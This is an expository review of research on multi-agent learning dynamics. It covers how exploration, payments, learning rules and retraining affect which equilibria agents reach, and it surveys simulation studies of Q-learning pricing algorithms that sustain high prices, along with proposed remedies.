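*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) shows that for any number M, however large, there is a game in which temporary exploration multiplies every agent's long-run payoff by at least M, and another in which it divides them all by at least M. Exploration by a single agent can be enough to cause either outcome.

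A stag hunt shows how the loss can be so large. Suppose two hunters get 100 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. A hunter who goes for stag alone gets 0, and one who goes for hare while the other hunts stag gets 99.5. A hunter who switches from stag to hare while the other stays with stag loses only 0.5, but one who switches from hare to stag while the other stays with hare loses 1, so hare is risk-dominant. The equilibrium at stag disappears at a temperature of about 0.16, when each hunter is still choosing stag nearly 88 per cent of the time. A little more exploration moves both to hare, where they stay after it ends, getting 1 each instead of 100. If a hunter who chose hare always got 1, whatever the other did, stag would be risk-dominant, and the same temporary increase in exploration would take a pair stuck at hare from 1 each to 100.

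Leonardos and Piliouras plot all resting points as a surface over the two players' temperatures and explain the outcomes by its shape. When both players prefer the same equilibrium, the surface has two separate pieces. Enough exploration by either player moves the pair from one piece to the other, and lowering the temperature doesn't move them back. The second piece leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, whether or not that one has the higher payoff. In their stag hunt, the hunters start near an equilibrium worth 3 each and finish at one worth 1.5 each.

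When the players prefer different equilibria, the surface can be connected, and the pair may cross it and come back. In two runs of one such game, player 1 followed the same exploration schedule both times, player 2 followed a different one each time, and the runs ended at opposite equilibria. Leonardos and Piliouras also tested a larger game with ten actions per player and random payoffs. Runs from a hundred starting points first settled in various places, but after exploration rose and fell again, they all ended at the same equilibrium, which happened to be the best one.

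If the wrong equilibrium is risk-dominant, a planner can also try changing the payoffs temporarily. In the A/B game, raising the payoff for choosing A against B from 0 to 1.5 makes A risk-dominant, though all-B is still an equilibrium. Any temperature above about 0.16 would then move the population from B to A. After that, the planner could lower the temperature and then remove the extra payoff, since all-A is stable under the original payoffs.

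### What a planner would have to know

To use temporary exploration safely, a planner has to know where the agents will go when they choose almost at random. That depends on what each action earns against every other action, including mismatches that rarely occur once a population has settled. For example, records of a market stuck at B contain little evidence about what A would earn there. If the agents want different things, the planner also has to know how much each one explores and be able to change their exploration rates in the right order.

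The planner also has to know how close the population is to a bifurcation. Wolpert and colleagues warn that a small outside disturbance can push players off a good equilibrium near the edge of the surface, and that restoring the old conditions doesn't bring them back. They suggest that a society might do better to stay away from such edges, even if that lowers the total payoff.

Where agents settle can depend on how fast they learn as well as how much they explore. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) examines a repeated game in which agents can learn either to always defect or to cooperate until the other defects and then punish it forever. If the agents adjust their behaviour more slowly, the equilibria stay the same, but some starting points lead to a different one. Depending on the payoffs, this can make either cooperation or defection more likely.

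A more basic problem is that the smooth equation doesn't describe ordinary Q-learning. Its derivation assumes that every estimate changes at every step, but in ordinary Q-learning the estimates for rarely chosen actions lag behind. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) tests how much this matters in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

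The smooth equation predicted that two players would settle within a few hundred steps. In one simulated run, ordinary Q-learning players with the same temperature seemed to have settled on cooperation, but after about two million steps they abandoned it and entered a cycle that never stopped. The cycles appeared when the players gave future rewards enough weight, although that weight has no effect in the smooth equation. Programs that collect between a thousand and ten thousand rounds of experience before each update do follow the equation well.

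The procedures in Yang and colleagues and in Leonardos and colleagues both require the planner to wait until the agents have settled before changing the temperature again. Goll and colleagues' run shows that a planner could wait a million steps and still be wrong about whether the agents have settled.

Ordinary Q-learning may still show the same qualitative behavior in some games. *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) studies players who choose positions from which to attract resources. Theory predicts that their symmetric equilibrium becomes unstable when each player's reach falls below a certain value. Q-learning players abandoned the equilibrium near that value, but the exact point differed systematically from the smooth model's. A planner relying on a calculated critical temperature would need a margin for error and should expect to find the real threshold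 by trial.

The smooth equation also leaves out lock-in caused by out-of-date estimates, like those that kept prices high in Asker and colleagues' simulations. In the equation, every estimate keeps up with the payoffs, even for actions the agents neglect. Agents can still get stuck because of the payoffs, but not because an estimate is out of date. We therefore can't use the equation to work out how much exploration would correct a false estimate.

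### The symmetry trap

So far the agents have needed to match each other. Sometimes they need to do different things, such as searching different areas or taking turns to give way. Copies of the same program can then get stuck because they are identical.

Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If both start with the same probability of choosing A, they face the same payoffs, so under the smooth equation their probabilities stay equal for ever and drift towards one half. Their choices then differ in only half the rounds, and each agent averages 0.5. If one always chose A and the other always chose B, each would earn 1 every round.

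In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents that learn by gradient methods, which adjust a program's parameters in small steps towards higher reward. In symmetric games that reward two agents for choosing differently, agents with identical starting parameters converge to the one equilibrium in which both randomise in the same way. This equilibrium is a saddle point, which means the agents approach it as long as their parameters stay identical but can move away once they differ.

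More exploration can make this trap harder to escape. In the simple two-agent example, any small difference between the agents grows and eventually frees them if the temperature is below one half, but shrinks if it is above. Karuturi and colleagues derive a stricter condition for agents with different architectures (program designs), which stay trapped unless the difference between them exceeds a threshold. Replacing one agent with a slightly modified copy may therefore not free them.

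Karuturi and colleagues also tested the theory on simple learning agents, on firms choosing how much to produce, and on LLMs in repeated Hawk-Dove, a game in which each player wants the other to back down but a fight is the worst result for both. They report abrupt changes at the predicted thresholds and significant losses when the agents were alike.

Independent randomness can also make identical agents act differently. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues prove in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that two copies of a program with the same input and no randomness get the lowest possible payoff when they need to differ and the highest possible when they need to match. Agents that use randomness, or run sufficiently different programs, can often differ when they need to. In the paper's experiments, LLMs were extremely good at choosing the same action but worse than people at choosing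 different actions when differing was rewarded.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues had copies of thirteen models play single rounds without communicating. The only information each copy had about the others was that they ran the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Several small open models scored above zero when they had to match, but below −0.5 in games that rewarded different choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the latter games, so sharing a model does not always prevent agents from taking different roles. Because the models played only single rounds, the results don't show whether the weaker ones would have learned to take different roles with practice.

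Differences between agents that come only from their starting points may not last. In *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025), agents began with different records of which actions they regretted not taking, but learning led all the agents within each population to the same policy. A lasting difference in design or assigned role is a safer remedy for the symmetry trap. In games that reward matching, though, lasting differences can be the problem. Differences in risk attitude kept Mohammadi and colleagues' population split between A and B.

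## Theory: payments, learning rules and retraining as ways out

A planner can make any action worth choosing by paying agents to take it, but paying forever may cost more than the change in behavior is worth. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) shows how a planner (the "mediator") can offer large payments while paying out less and less per round.

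### Payments that shrink

The method works on no-regret learners, which are agents whose regret per round shrinks towards zero. An agent's regret after T rounds is what the best single fixed action would have earned against the others' actual play, minus what the agent earned. With standard learning algorithms, total regret grows roughly as the square root of T.

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the mediator wants to move the agents to an equilibrium in which each plays a single target action. After each round, the mediator pays each agent that chose its target a small bonus α if all the others chose theirs, and 1 + α if any did not. Agents that chose something else get no payment. Each agent then does better by at least α from choosing its target than from any other action, whatever the others do.

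In the A/B game, dividing the payoffs by 4 puts them on this scale. When everyone plays B, each agent gets 0.5, and an agent that switches to A alone now gets 1 + α instead of 0. Once everyone plays A, the mediator pays only α.

Choosing the size of the bonus, α, involves a trade-off. An agent adds at least α to its regret each time it misses the target, so a smaller bonus allows more misses, and the mediator may owe the large payment in those rounds. Zhang and colleagues choose α so that both the average payment and the share of rounds off target shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4). The total payment can still grow as T^(3/4). If the game lasts 10,000 times as long, the upper bound on the average payment falls to a tenth of its value, but the bound on the total rises a thousandfold. For two agents whose regret is exactly √T, the average payment per agent per round is at most about 18 per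 cent of the largest payoff over a million rounds, and 1.8 per cent over ten billion.

No fixed total budget is enough for all no-regret learners. Zhang and colleagues prove this with agents designed to return to the bad equilibrium whenever the payments on offer allow it. Each time the mediator prevents this, the agents respond in a way that costs the mediator more than half a unit, so the money eventually runs out. The mediator needs an unlimited budget because it doesn't know how the agents learn. For smooth Q-learning agents at a low temperature, a temporary payment would be enough, much as a temporary tax can be.

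The mediator must know the payoffs and a limit on each agent's regret, and it must see every action. If each round consists of several moves, no fixed cap on the payment per round works in every game unless the mediator also knows what agents would have done in situations that never arose. Without that knowledge, it can still succeed by letting its largest offer grow with the number of rounds, T, but the average payment then shrinks only as T^(−1/8). If the target requires agents to randomise, payments alone can fail, and the mediator must also recommend actions to them privately.

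Competitive pricing could also be a target, but sellers earn almost nothing from it. Someone who owns two agents could keep one off target so that the other collects 1 + α. The guarantee rules this out only by assuming that every agent is a no-regret learner, and it doesn't cover Q-learning programs that give up profit now for more later.

### Learning rules that drop losing prices

A regulator could instead require sellers to use no-regret learning, but this alone doesn't prevent high prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that two no-regret sellers can keep prices arbitrarily far above the competitive level.

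Their construction works, for example, when costs are zero, customers always buy from one of the two sellers, and the competitive price is 2. Both sellers charge 10 in 100 rounds out of 101 and 1,000 in the remaining one, always changing price at the same time. Each averages about 9.90 a round. The best fixed price against this pattern is about 993, which would earn 9.82, so neither seller has any regret. But when the price is 10, each seller earns 5 and could earn about 7 by charging 8 instead.

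Ordinary regret misses this because it compares the seller's record only with charging a single price in every round. Swap regret (or internal or calibrated regret) also measures what the seller would have gained by replacing one price with another every time, such as charging 8 whenever it had charged 10.

Nisan and Zerah identify a weaker condition that is still enough to bring prices down. They call an action empirically dominated if some other action would have earned more in all but a small share δ of the rounds so far. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for any error rate ε, there is a δ above zero for which it chooses such actions in at most a share ε of rounds in the long run, whatever its opponents do. All learners without swap regret are domination-avoiding, and so are mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below another's.

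The proof works by repeated elimination. Suppose two sellers have no costs and can charge from 2 to 6, and each sells 10 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. A seller's best reply is then (10 + r)/4, which lies between 3 and 4. Any price above 4 always earns less than 4 would, and any price below 3 always earns less than 3 would, so both sellers learn to drop those prices. Once both charge between 3 and 4, the best reply lies between 3.25 and 3.50, and they drop everything outside that range too. The next range is 3.31 to 3.38, and the ranges keep narrowing towards the competitive price of 3.33. The sellers would jointly earn the most if both charged 5, but they drop that price in the first round.

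Nisan and Zerah prove that the same process works in a pricing market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Two domination-avoiding sellers choosing from any list of prices end up within two places on the list of the competitive price. Two standard no-regret methods also reached the competitive price in simulations of a million rounds.

This result doesn't apply to Q-learning programs, because they look ahead. A Q-learning seller can keep charging a price that earns less today because it has learned that a cut leads to low profits later. A domination-avoiding seller can't do this. Memory of past prices doesn't explain the difference, since a domination-avoiding agent that keeps separate records for a finite number of situations is still domination-avoiding. Such an agent also can't give up earnings today when doing so would help everybody, for example by cooperating in a repeated prisoner's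 dilemma.

The rule that breaks up a cartel also doesn't help in the A/B game. Neither action is always worse than the other, so elimination never begins. When the whole population plays B, B has beaten A in every round, so a domination-avoiding agent must avoid A. The rule would therefore keep these agents in their bad equilibrium.

Sellers often see only the profit from the price they charged. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, prove that mean-based learners still reach or come close to competitive prices with this limited feedback. In their simulations of other common methods, the only one besides Q-learning that kept prices high was UCB, which picks the price with the most optimistic profit estimate. It did so only when all sellers ran the same version. Prices fell quickly when some sellers used a different method,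 and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers.

### Penalising retaliation

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) presents CURB, a method that tries to stop Q-learning programs from punishing a rival's price cuts while still letting them take future rewards into account. During training, CURB subtracts a penalty from each seller's reward. The penalty depends on how much a rival's price cut changes the seller's subsequent behavior.

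Suppose a seller can charge a high or a low price. It charges the high price 90 per cent of the time after its rival has kept its price up, but only 20 per cent of the time after the rival has cut it. The two patterns differ by 0.7 on a scale from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1 (no overlap). A penalty strength of 0.2 would then reduce the seller's reward by 0.14 each round, where 1 is its share of the profit in a perfect cartel.

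Sivachandran and Paleja prove that with two sellers and a strong enough penalty, learning cannot settle on an equilibrium held up by punishment. But both sellers could still charge the cartel price whatever the other did. CURB therefore adds "belief injection". Every 100 rounds, each program also learns from five invented experiences in which it cuts its price and the rival doesn't retaliate.

In a simulated market with two sellers, combining the penalty with the invented experiences cut the collusion index from 0.88 to 0.003. The penalty alone reduced it only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it. With three sellers, the combination also brought the index close to zero with a stronger penalty. When the researchers forced one of two trained sellers to cut its price, an ordinary rival lowered its price too, while a rival trained with the penalty alone did not.

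The proof does not fully explain these results because it doesn't cover belief injection and requires a penalty strength at least as large as the whole range of possible profits, well above the 0.2 and 0.5 that worked in the tests. The penalty may also discourage ordinary competition. In the market with a competitive price of 3.33, a seller's best reply to a rival's lower price is to lower its own, and CURB can't easily distinguish that from punishment. This matters more in a real market, where costs and demand keep changing, than in a simulation where they are fixed.

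### When only one seller follows the rule

These rules are all meant for markets where every seller uses them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) examines a market where one seller commits to a no-regret rule and the other then chooses its own method. The seller with the lower price gets every customer, costs are zero, and the highest possible price is 1. If both sellers used mean-based learning rules, or both used no-swap-regret rules, the price would end up near 0.

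Suppose the second seller draws a price at random between 0 and 1 each round. If the learner charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25. The random seller wins half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. Customers pay 0.375 on average, even though the second seller never reacts and so cannot threaten anyone.

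The second seller can do better by drawing high prices more often. If the chance that its price exceeds p is c/p, for any p between c and 1, the learner earns c whatever it charges in that range. Adjusting the odds slightly makes a price just under 1 the learner's most profitable choice. The second seller undercuts that price most of the time and earns c × ln(1/c), which is highest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and customers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same figures numerically for up to 200 price levels.

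They also prove that if the first seller has no swap regret, the two methods can form an equilibrium, up to an error that vanishes over time, so neither seller could earn noticeably more by changing its method. The result challenges the usual view among economists that high prices require either threats or a seller that fails to maximise its profit.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) replies that an audit of both sellers would catch the second one. Against the prices the learner actually charged, the second seller could have earned almost 1 a round by always charging slightly less, so its regret is large. It has good reason to accept that regret, because the learner would respond to steady undercutting by cutting its own price. But an audit only has to find that a seller keeps passing up profit that its rival's prices made available, without proving a threat or an intention.

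### Sellers that break ranks

A seller that switches to no-regret learning can undermine an established cartel. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) model sellers whose AI agents keep prices high in a repeated-game equilibrium. One seller then abandons its agent and sets prices by hand, which they represent as no-regret learning, while the other agents keep their original strategies.

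Suppose ten sellers charge 1 and earn 0.1 each, and all of them would drop their price to 0 forever if anyone charged less. The no-regret seller soon tries a lower price, and the market price falls to 0. But a threat to drop only to 0.1 would also deter a seller that looks ahead, because it could then earn at most the 0.1 it earns now. If the sellers use that threat instead, the price falls only to about 0.1.

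With N sellers, a more elaborate threat can keep the price at about (ln N + 1)/N, which is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. No equilibrium can keep the price higher than this by more than a constant factor, as long as the seller that switches earned no more than the median profit. If the most profitable seller switches, the price may hardly change, because the others may already be letting that seller undercut them.

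When several sellers switch, it no longer matters which ones they are or what strategies the rest follow. With M no-regret sellers, the average price can't exceed about M/e^(M−1):

| Sellers that switch | Highest possible average price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.001 |

A single switch is much less reliable if the remaining agents can adapt. Collina and colleagues prove that if those agents know who has switched, and to what strategy, they can form a new equilibrium with a price close to 1, however many sellers there are. They no longer have to carry out the threats that kept the old equilibrium in place. A price drop soon after one seller changes its method doesn't show that the market has escaped for good, because the other firms may retrain.

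### Why a profitable firm would change its rule

Choosing a learning rule is itself a game between firms, and the safe choice is often unstable. In the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study, two sellers would each earn 0.5 at the cartel price, but almost nothing if both used safe rules, which have no swap regret. If one of them then switched to random pricing, each could earn about 0.37. So even if a regulator persuaded both sellers to adopt safe rules, each would have a reason to drop them.

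In Collina and colleagues' model, too, no seller can noticeably raise its profit by switching, because the sellers start in an equilibrium. A firm might still switch because it distrusts the software or fears prosecution. The price is sure to fall only when a seller with modest profits switches, so Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators might audit the less profitable sellers as well as the most profitable ones.

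Compulsion can also go wrong. Some recent laws and proposals try to stop pricing algorithms from exchanging information, even implicitly. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that in some games, a learner with no swap regret and an opponent from a broad class of learning algorithms inevitably create a record of play that contains valuable information. A ban on all such information could therefore exclude the learning rules that lead to competitive prices.

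These conflicts are much milder in the A/B game, where every owner gains from moving to A. The owners need to agree on a date and trust each other to keep to it, but they don't need a permanent auditor.

### Retraining on data that other systems have shaped

Many firms retrain their models at intervals instead of letting them learn continuously. A new model learns from data that the other firms' deployed models helped to produce, and its own decisions affect what those models learn next. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for a single model that changes the data it predicts. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues later extended the theory to several models. Retraining has settled when training every model again on the data that the current models produce leaves them all unchanged. Repeated retraining is sure to reach this point if the data respond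 weakly enough to changes in the models.

Suppose the two sellers with a competitive price of 3.33 both start at the joint-maximum price of 5, and each seller's retrained model correctly finds the best reply to the rival's last price. If they retrain in turn, the first seller moves to 3.75, the second to 3.44 and the first again to 3.36. Each retraining leaves a quarter of the remaining gap to the competitive price, because a seller's best price moves by a quarter of any change in the rival's price. If they retrain at the same time, they reach the same point but need twice as many retrainings.

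With more firms, whether retraining settles can depend on the order in which the firms retrain. Suppose four firms choose how much to produce, costs are zero, and the price is 10 minus total output. Each firm's model treats the other firms' latest total output as fixed, so the firm's best choice is to subtract that total from 10 and halve the result. In equilibrium, each firm produces 2. If all start at 1.5 and retrain together, they move to 2.75, then 0.88, then 3.69, and end up alternating between 0 and 5. The swings occur because each model treats the latest shortage or glut as lasting, and all the firms react at once. If the firms retrain in turn, each is within 0.1 of the equilibrium after three passes. Retraining together also leads to the equilibrium if each firm moves only halfway to the best output under its new model.

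Changing prices together can also bias the models' estimates of demand. Suppose the two sellers have always raised and lowered their prices in step, and their models leave out the rival's price. A seller loses two sales when it raises its own price by 1 and gains one when its rival does the same. Because both increases always happen together, each model estimates a loss of only one sale, and the most profitable price under that estimate is 5, the cartel price. The model predicts that a cut to 3.75 would reduce profit from 25 to 23.4, but if only one seller made the cut, its profit would rise to 28.1. New data collected while both charge 5 can't correct the error, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium. The remedy is to change one seller's price while the other's stays the same.

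In coordination games, the problem is instead that the outcome can depend on the order in which agents retrain. Suppose two agents play the A/B game, one at A and the other at B, and each retrained model chooses the best reply to the other's last action. If they retrain together, they swap actions forever. If one retrains first, it switches to the other's action and both stay there. A planner could therefore reach the better equilibrium just by choosing which agent retrains first.

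If every agent already chooses B, no retraining order helps, because each new model learns from data in which the others choose B. Retraining most of the agents together gets the population out of all-B only if the planner trains them on data in which the others choose A.

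## Simulations: pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

A theorem about learning agents holds only for the learning rule it assumes, and few theorems cover Q-learning programs whose choices depend on past prices and expected future profit. Researchers mostly study such programs by simulation. This work starts from a 2020 experiment in which Calvano and colleagues let pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in an artificial market until the programs' behaviour stopped changing. Others have since used much the same market to debate why the prices stay high and to test ways of lowering them.

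### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Each seller has a unit cost of 1 and a slightly different product. In every period, both choose a price at the same time from a list of 15, ranging from 1.43 to 1.97. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the number of units it sells is

e^((2 − p)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end represents people who buy from neither seller. In a single round of competition, the equilibrium price is about 1.473. The sellers' combined profit would be highest at a price of about 1.925.

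Each program's only input is the two prices from the previous period. Each can choose from 15 prices, so there are 225 possible situations, and each program keeps a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. At first, both programs choose at random. The chance of a random choice then falls steadily, to about two thirds after 100,000 periods and under 2 per cent after a million. A session ends when neither program's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

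Calvano and colleagues measured the results with the collusion index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

At a price of 1.473 each seller earns 0.223 a period, and at 1.925 each earns 0.3375. Pairs that settled on a single price often chose 1.78, where each sells 0.414 units and earns 0.323. Their index is (0.323 − 0.223) / (0.3375 − 0.223), or about 0.87.

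The average over 1,000 sessions was 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Some later studies calculate the index from prices instead of profits, which gives lower figures. Two sellers charging 1.78 score 0.68 on a price index, because their price is about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the joint-maximum price, but they already collect most of the extra profit.

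### After a forced price cut

Once a session had settled, Calvano and colleagues took control of one seller for a single period and made it charge the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. Both programs then chose for themselves again. Suppose both had been charging 1.78. The best cut is to about 1.60, which raises the seller's profit from 0.323 to 0.355. In the next period, the rival drops to about 1.54, and the seller that made the cut charges only slightly more. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, so the seller gains 0.032 in one period and loses 0.073 in the next. It keeps earning less than before the cut until prices recover, which usually took five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of sessions, the cut did not raise the seller's profit overall.

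Other results pointed to punishment. When the programs gave future profit little weight, with a discount factor of 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices also ended up close to the competitive level. After a small forced price cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which Calvano and colleagues thought would be hard to explain if prices were just returning to a stable level.

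### Punishment or poor learning

High prices can also last because the programs have never learned that undercutting is profitable. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) lists both this kind of statistical mistake and learned tit-for-tat as causes, and contrasts such programs with learning rules that provably reach competitive prices. Asker and colleagues' simulations ruled out tit-for-tat punishment, so only mistakes could explain the high prices.

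Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replied that Asker and colleagues' programs explored mechanically, and that programs exploring at random do learn genuine collusion. A program explores mechanically when its estimate of every price's value starts too high. Trying a price lowers its estimate, so the program moves on until it finds a price whose estimate stays above the rest. The 2020 experiment had included a version of this, with high starting estimates and no random exploration, and the sellers colluded almost perfectly.

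Random exploration can also fail if it ends too soon. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs that used batteries to store and trade electricity, and found that imperfect exploration could explain their seemingly collusive behaviour. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, analysed programs without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. If exploration fades too quickly, the programs can get stuck with estimates that favour cooperation and explore too little to correct them.

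Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that sellers that remember last period's prices can get stuck in the same way. Suppose all estimates start at zero and every price brings some profit. If both sellers happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase, the estimate for that price rises above zero while the others stay at zero, so both keep charging it. They could also get stuck at the competitive price this way. The proof shows that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, but its bound comes from one unlikely sequence of choices and doesn't show how often this happens.

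Two programs' errors can also reinforce each other, a mechanism that Chica and colleagues credit to Banchio and Mantegazza. Suppose one program discovers a profitable low price and its rival soon cuts its price too. The low price now earns little for either of them, so both programs' estimates of its value fall at about the same time, while their estimates for the high price stay where they were when both charged it. The two programs then return to the high price together, although neither has punished the other.

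### A test that separates the explanations

Programs could respond to a forced price cut with a price war without having learned any rule that makes cuts unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched off their learning and repeated the forced cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 98 per cent of all pairs both sellers later returned to their old prices.

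They then forced one seller to raise its price to the joint-maximum level. In 960 pairs the rival again cut its price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51. Epivent and Lambin had already found price wars after price increases. Cutting the price in response to an increase is an odd way to protect a high price, but a rule that punishes any departure from the usual price, up or down, can still be part of an equilibrium.

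The return to high prices is also weak evidence of punishment. In 914 pairs, the programs ended up at the same prices, or in the same repeating cycle of prices, whichever of the 225 situations they started from, so they would have returned after any disturbance. Tables filled with random numbers led back to the starting prices after 70 per cent of forced changes, compared with 99 per cent for trained programs, though the random tables took nearly three times as long. But a rule that punishes and then forgives would also return to the same prices from every situation, so these findings don't rule out punishment.

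A more direct test is to calculate the most profitable plan against the rival's fixed table, including cuts that last many periods. If the threat of punishment is enough to keep prices high, no plan should earn more than keeping them there. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in all but one pair, at least one seller could have earned more, with an average gain of 17.5 per cent. A one-period cut was still unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, so the rival's reaction deters the simplest kind of undercutting.

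These better plans may be hard to find by trial and error. A single cut would add only about 11 per cent to one period's profit even before the rival reacted, so the best plans probably also steer the rival towards prices that are more profitable to undercut. The calculation also assumes that the rival never learns, and a rival that kept updating its table might stop these plans from working.

Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, reported that both sellers were already playing a best reply in about half their sessions, and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the results differ because the earlier calculation covered only one-step changes. That may not be right, because Calvano and colleagues describe working out full best replies to the rival's final strategy. Training could explain part of the difference, since the 1,024 pairs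 stopped training after two million steps whether or not they had settled. In five more pairs trained until they had settled, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent, but five pairs are too few to decide the question.

The right remedy depends on why prices stay high. Better information about other prices can correct out-of-date estimates, and it was enough in Asker and colleagues' simulations, but it doesn't stop a rival from retaliating. If sellers have learned to expect a price war, a remedy has to prevent retaliation and also teach sellers that it has stopped. CURB, the method that Sivachandran and Paleja tested in this market, does both. However, its invented experiences of unpunished price cuts would also correct out-of-date estimates, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

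### Exploration that never ends

If fading exploration causes the problem, requiring programs to keep exploring might solve it. Abada and colleagues show that programs without memory do not end up cooperating if they explore at a constant rate for long enough. They also simulated firms that choose how much to produce and remember one period. Cooperation among these firms became less common as the final exploration rate rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

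Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, show that permanent exploration isn't always enough. They studied two Q-learning players that remember the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and never stop exploring or learning. Because such a pair never settles permanently into one pattern, they measured the share of time it spends in each.

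Cooperation survives mostly through a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. A player cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects if their choices differed. If one player defects by chance, both defect in the next round and cooperate again in the round after that. A stricter rule, under which players cooperate only after mutual cooperation, does not restore cooperation after a defection, and it was almost absent from the simulations.

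Meylahn and Schäfer also derive a rule of thumb for when this strategy is more stable than constant defection. Let a player earn 1 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0. Let R be the payoff to each when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and ε the share of rounds in which a player chooses at random. The discount factor must then be above

2(1 + P − R) / {(1 − ε) × [2(R − P) − ε(1 + R − P)]}

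If R is 0.8 and P is 0.1, the threshold discount factor is 0.43 when exploration is very rare, 0.54 when ε is 10 per cent and 0.71 when it is 20 per cent. Above about 31 per cent, no discount factor is high enough. More exploration therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, but a patient pair can keep cooperating despite a lot of it. A firm is unlikely to accept enough exploration to rule out cooperation, because it would have to choose about a third of its prices at random.

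The researchers checked the rule in 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, running each for 200 million rounds from ten starting points. The rule was good at predicting when mutual defection stops dominating but much worse at predicting when mutual cooperation takes over, because players near the boundary often make different choices. The game is also much simpler than a market with 15 prices. Meylahn and Schäfer don't call the result collusion yet, since that would require showing that firms have a reason to use such programs.

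Pricing algorithms might not learn to keep prices high if firms choose how much the algorithms explore. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), each firm chooses a constant exploration rate and has an incentive to explore more than its rival, which makes collusion harder to sustain. How the algorithms explore also matters. The paper describes a proof by Dolgopolov about two Q-learning programs in a prisoner's dilemma. As exploration becomes very rare, mutual defection is the only stochastically stable outcome if the programs explore by picking actions uniformly at random, but logit exploration can leave room for some cooperation.

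Noise in what the sellers observe seems to help less. Sivachandran and Paleja simulated firms that saw only a noisy version of each other's output, and this only partly reduced the collusion index.

### New rivals

Another way to disturb the pattern is to replace the rival each program learned from. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs in a market like Calvano and colleagues', with 20 prices and eight cost levels. During training, the average index at each cost level was between 0.70 and 0.87. They then switched off learning and matched each program with one from another session that differed only in its random numbers. Profits fell to about the competitive level on average, and more rounds of play didn't restore them. When the new rival also had different costs, the index fell by 72 per cent on average.

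Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar result in 2,000 new matchings, where their price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so a mismatch in prices doesn't explain the drop. Each program had trained mainly in the situations that arose with its old rival. A new rival puts it in other situations, for which its table contains mostly early estimates.

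Most of the trained programs did not keep prices high even when matched with a seller designed to cooperate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each program with a scripted seller that charged a high price until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut the scripted seller.

The effect of replacing a rival wears off if the programs keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their sellers with learning still on but exploration off, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2 and then rose quickly. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original learning time, at a somewhat lower index than before. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw high profits return with continued learning, though only after many rounds.

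A regulator could try to interrupt collusion repeatedly. Calvano and colleagues tested something close to this by letting one firm enter and leave the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The index fell below 0.60, fewer than 10 per cent of sessions reached an equilibrium, and price cuts became profitable in a sizeable share of cases. This hindered collusion more than any other change they made to the market, but prices were still well above the competitive level.

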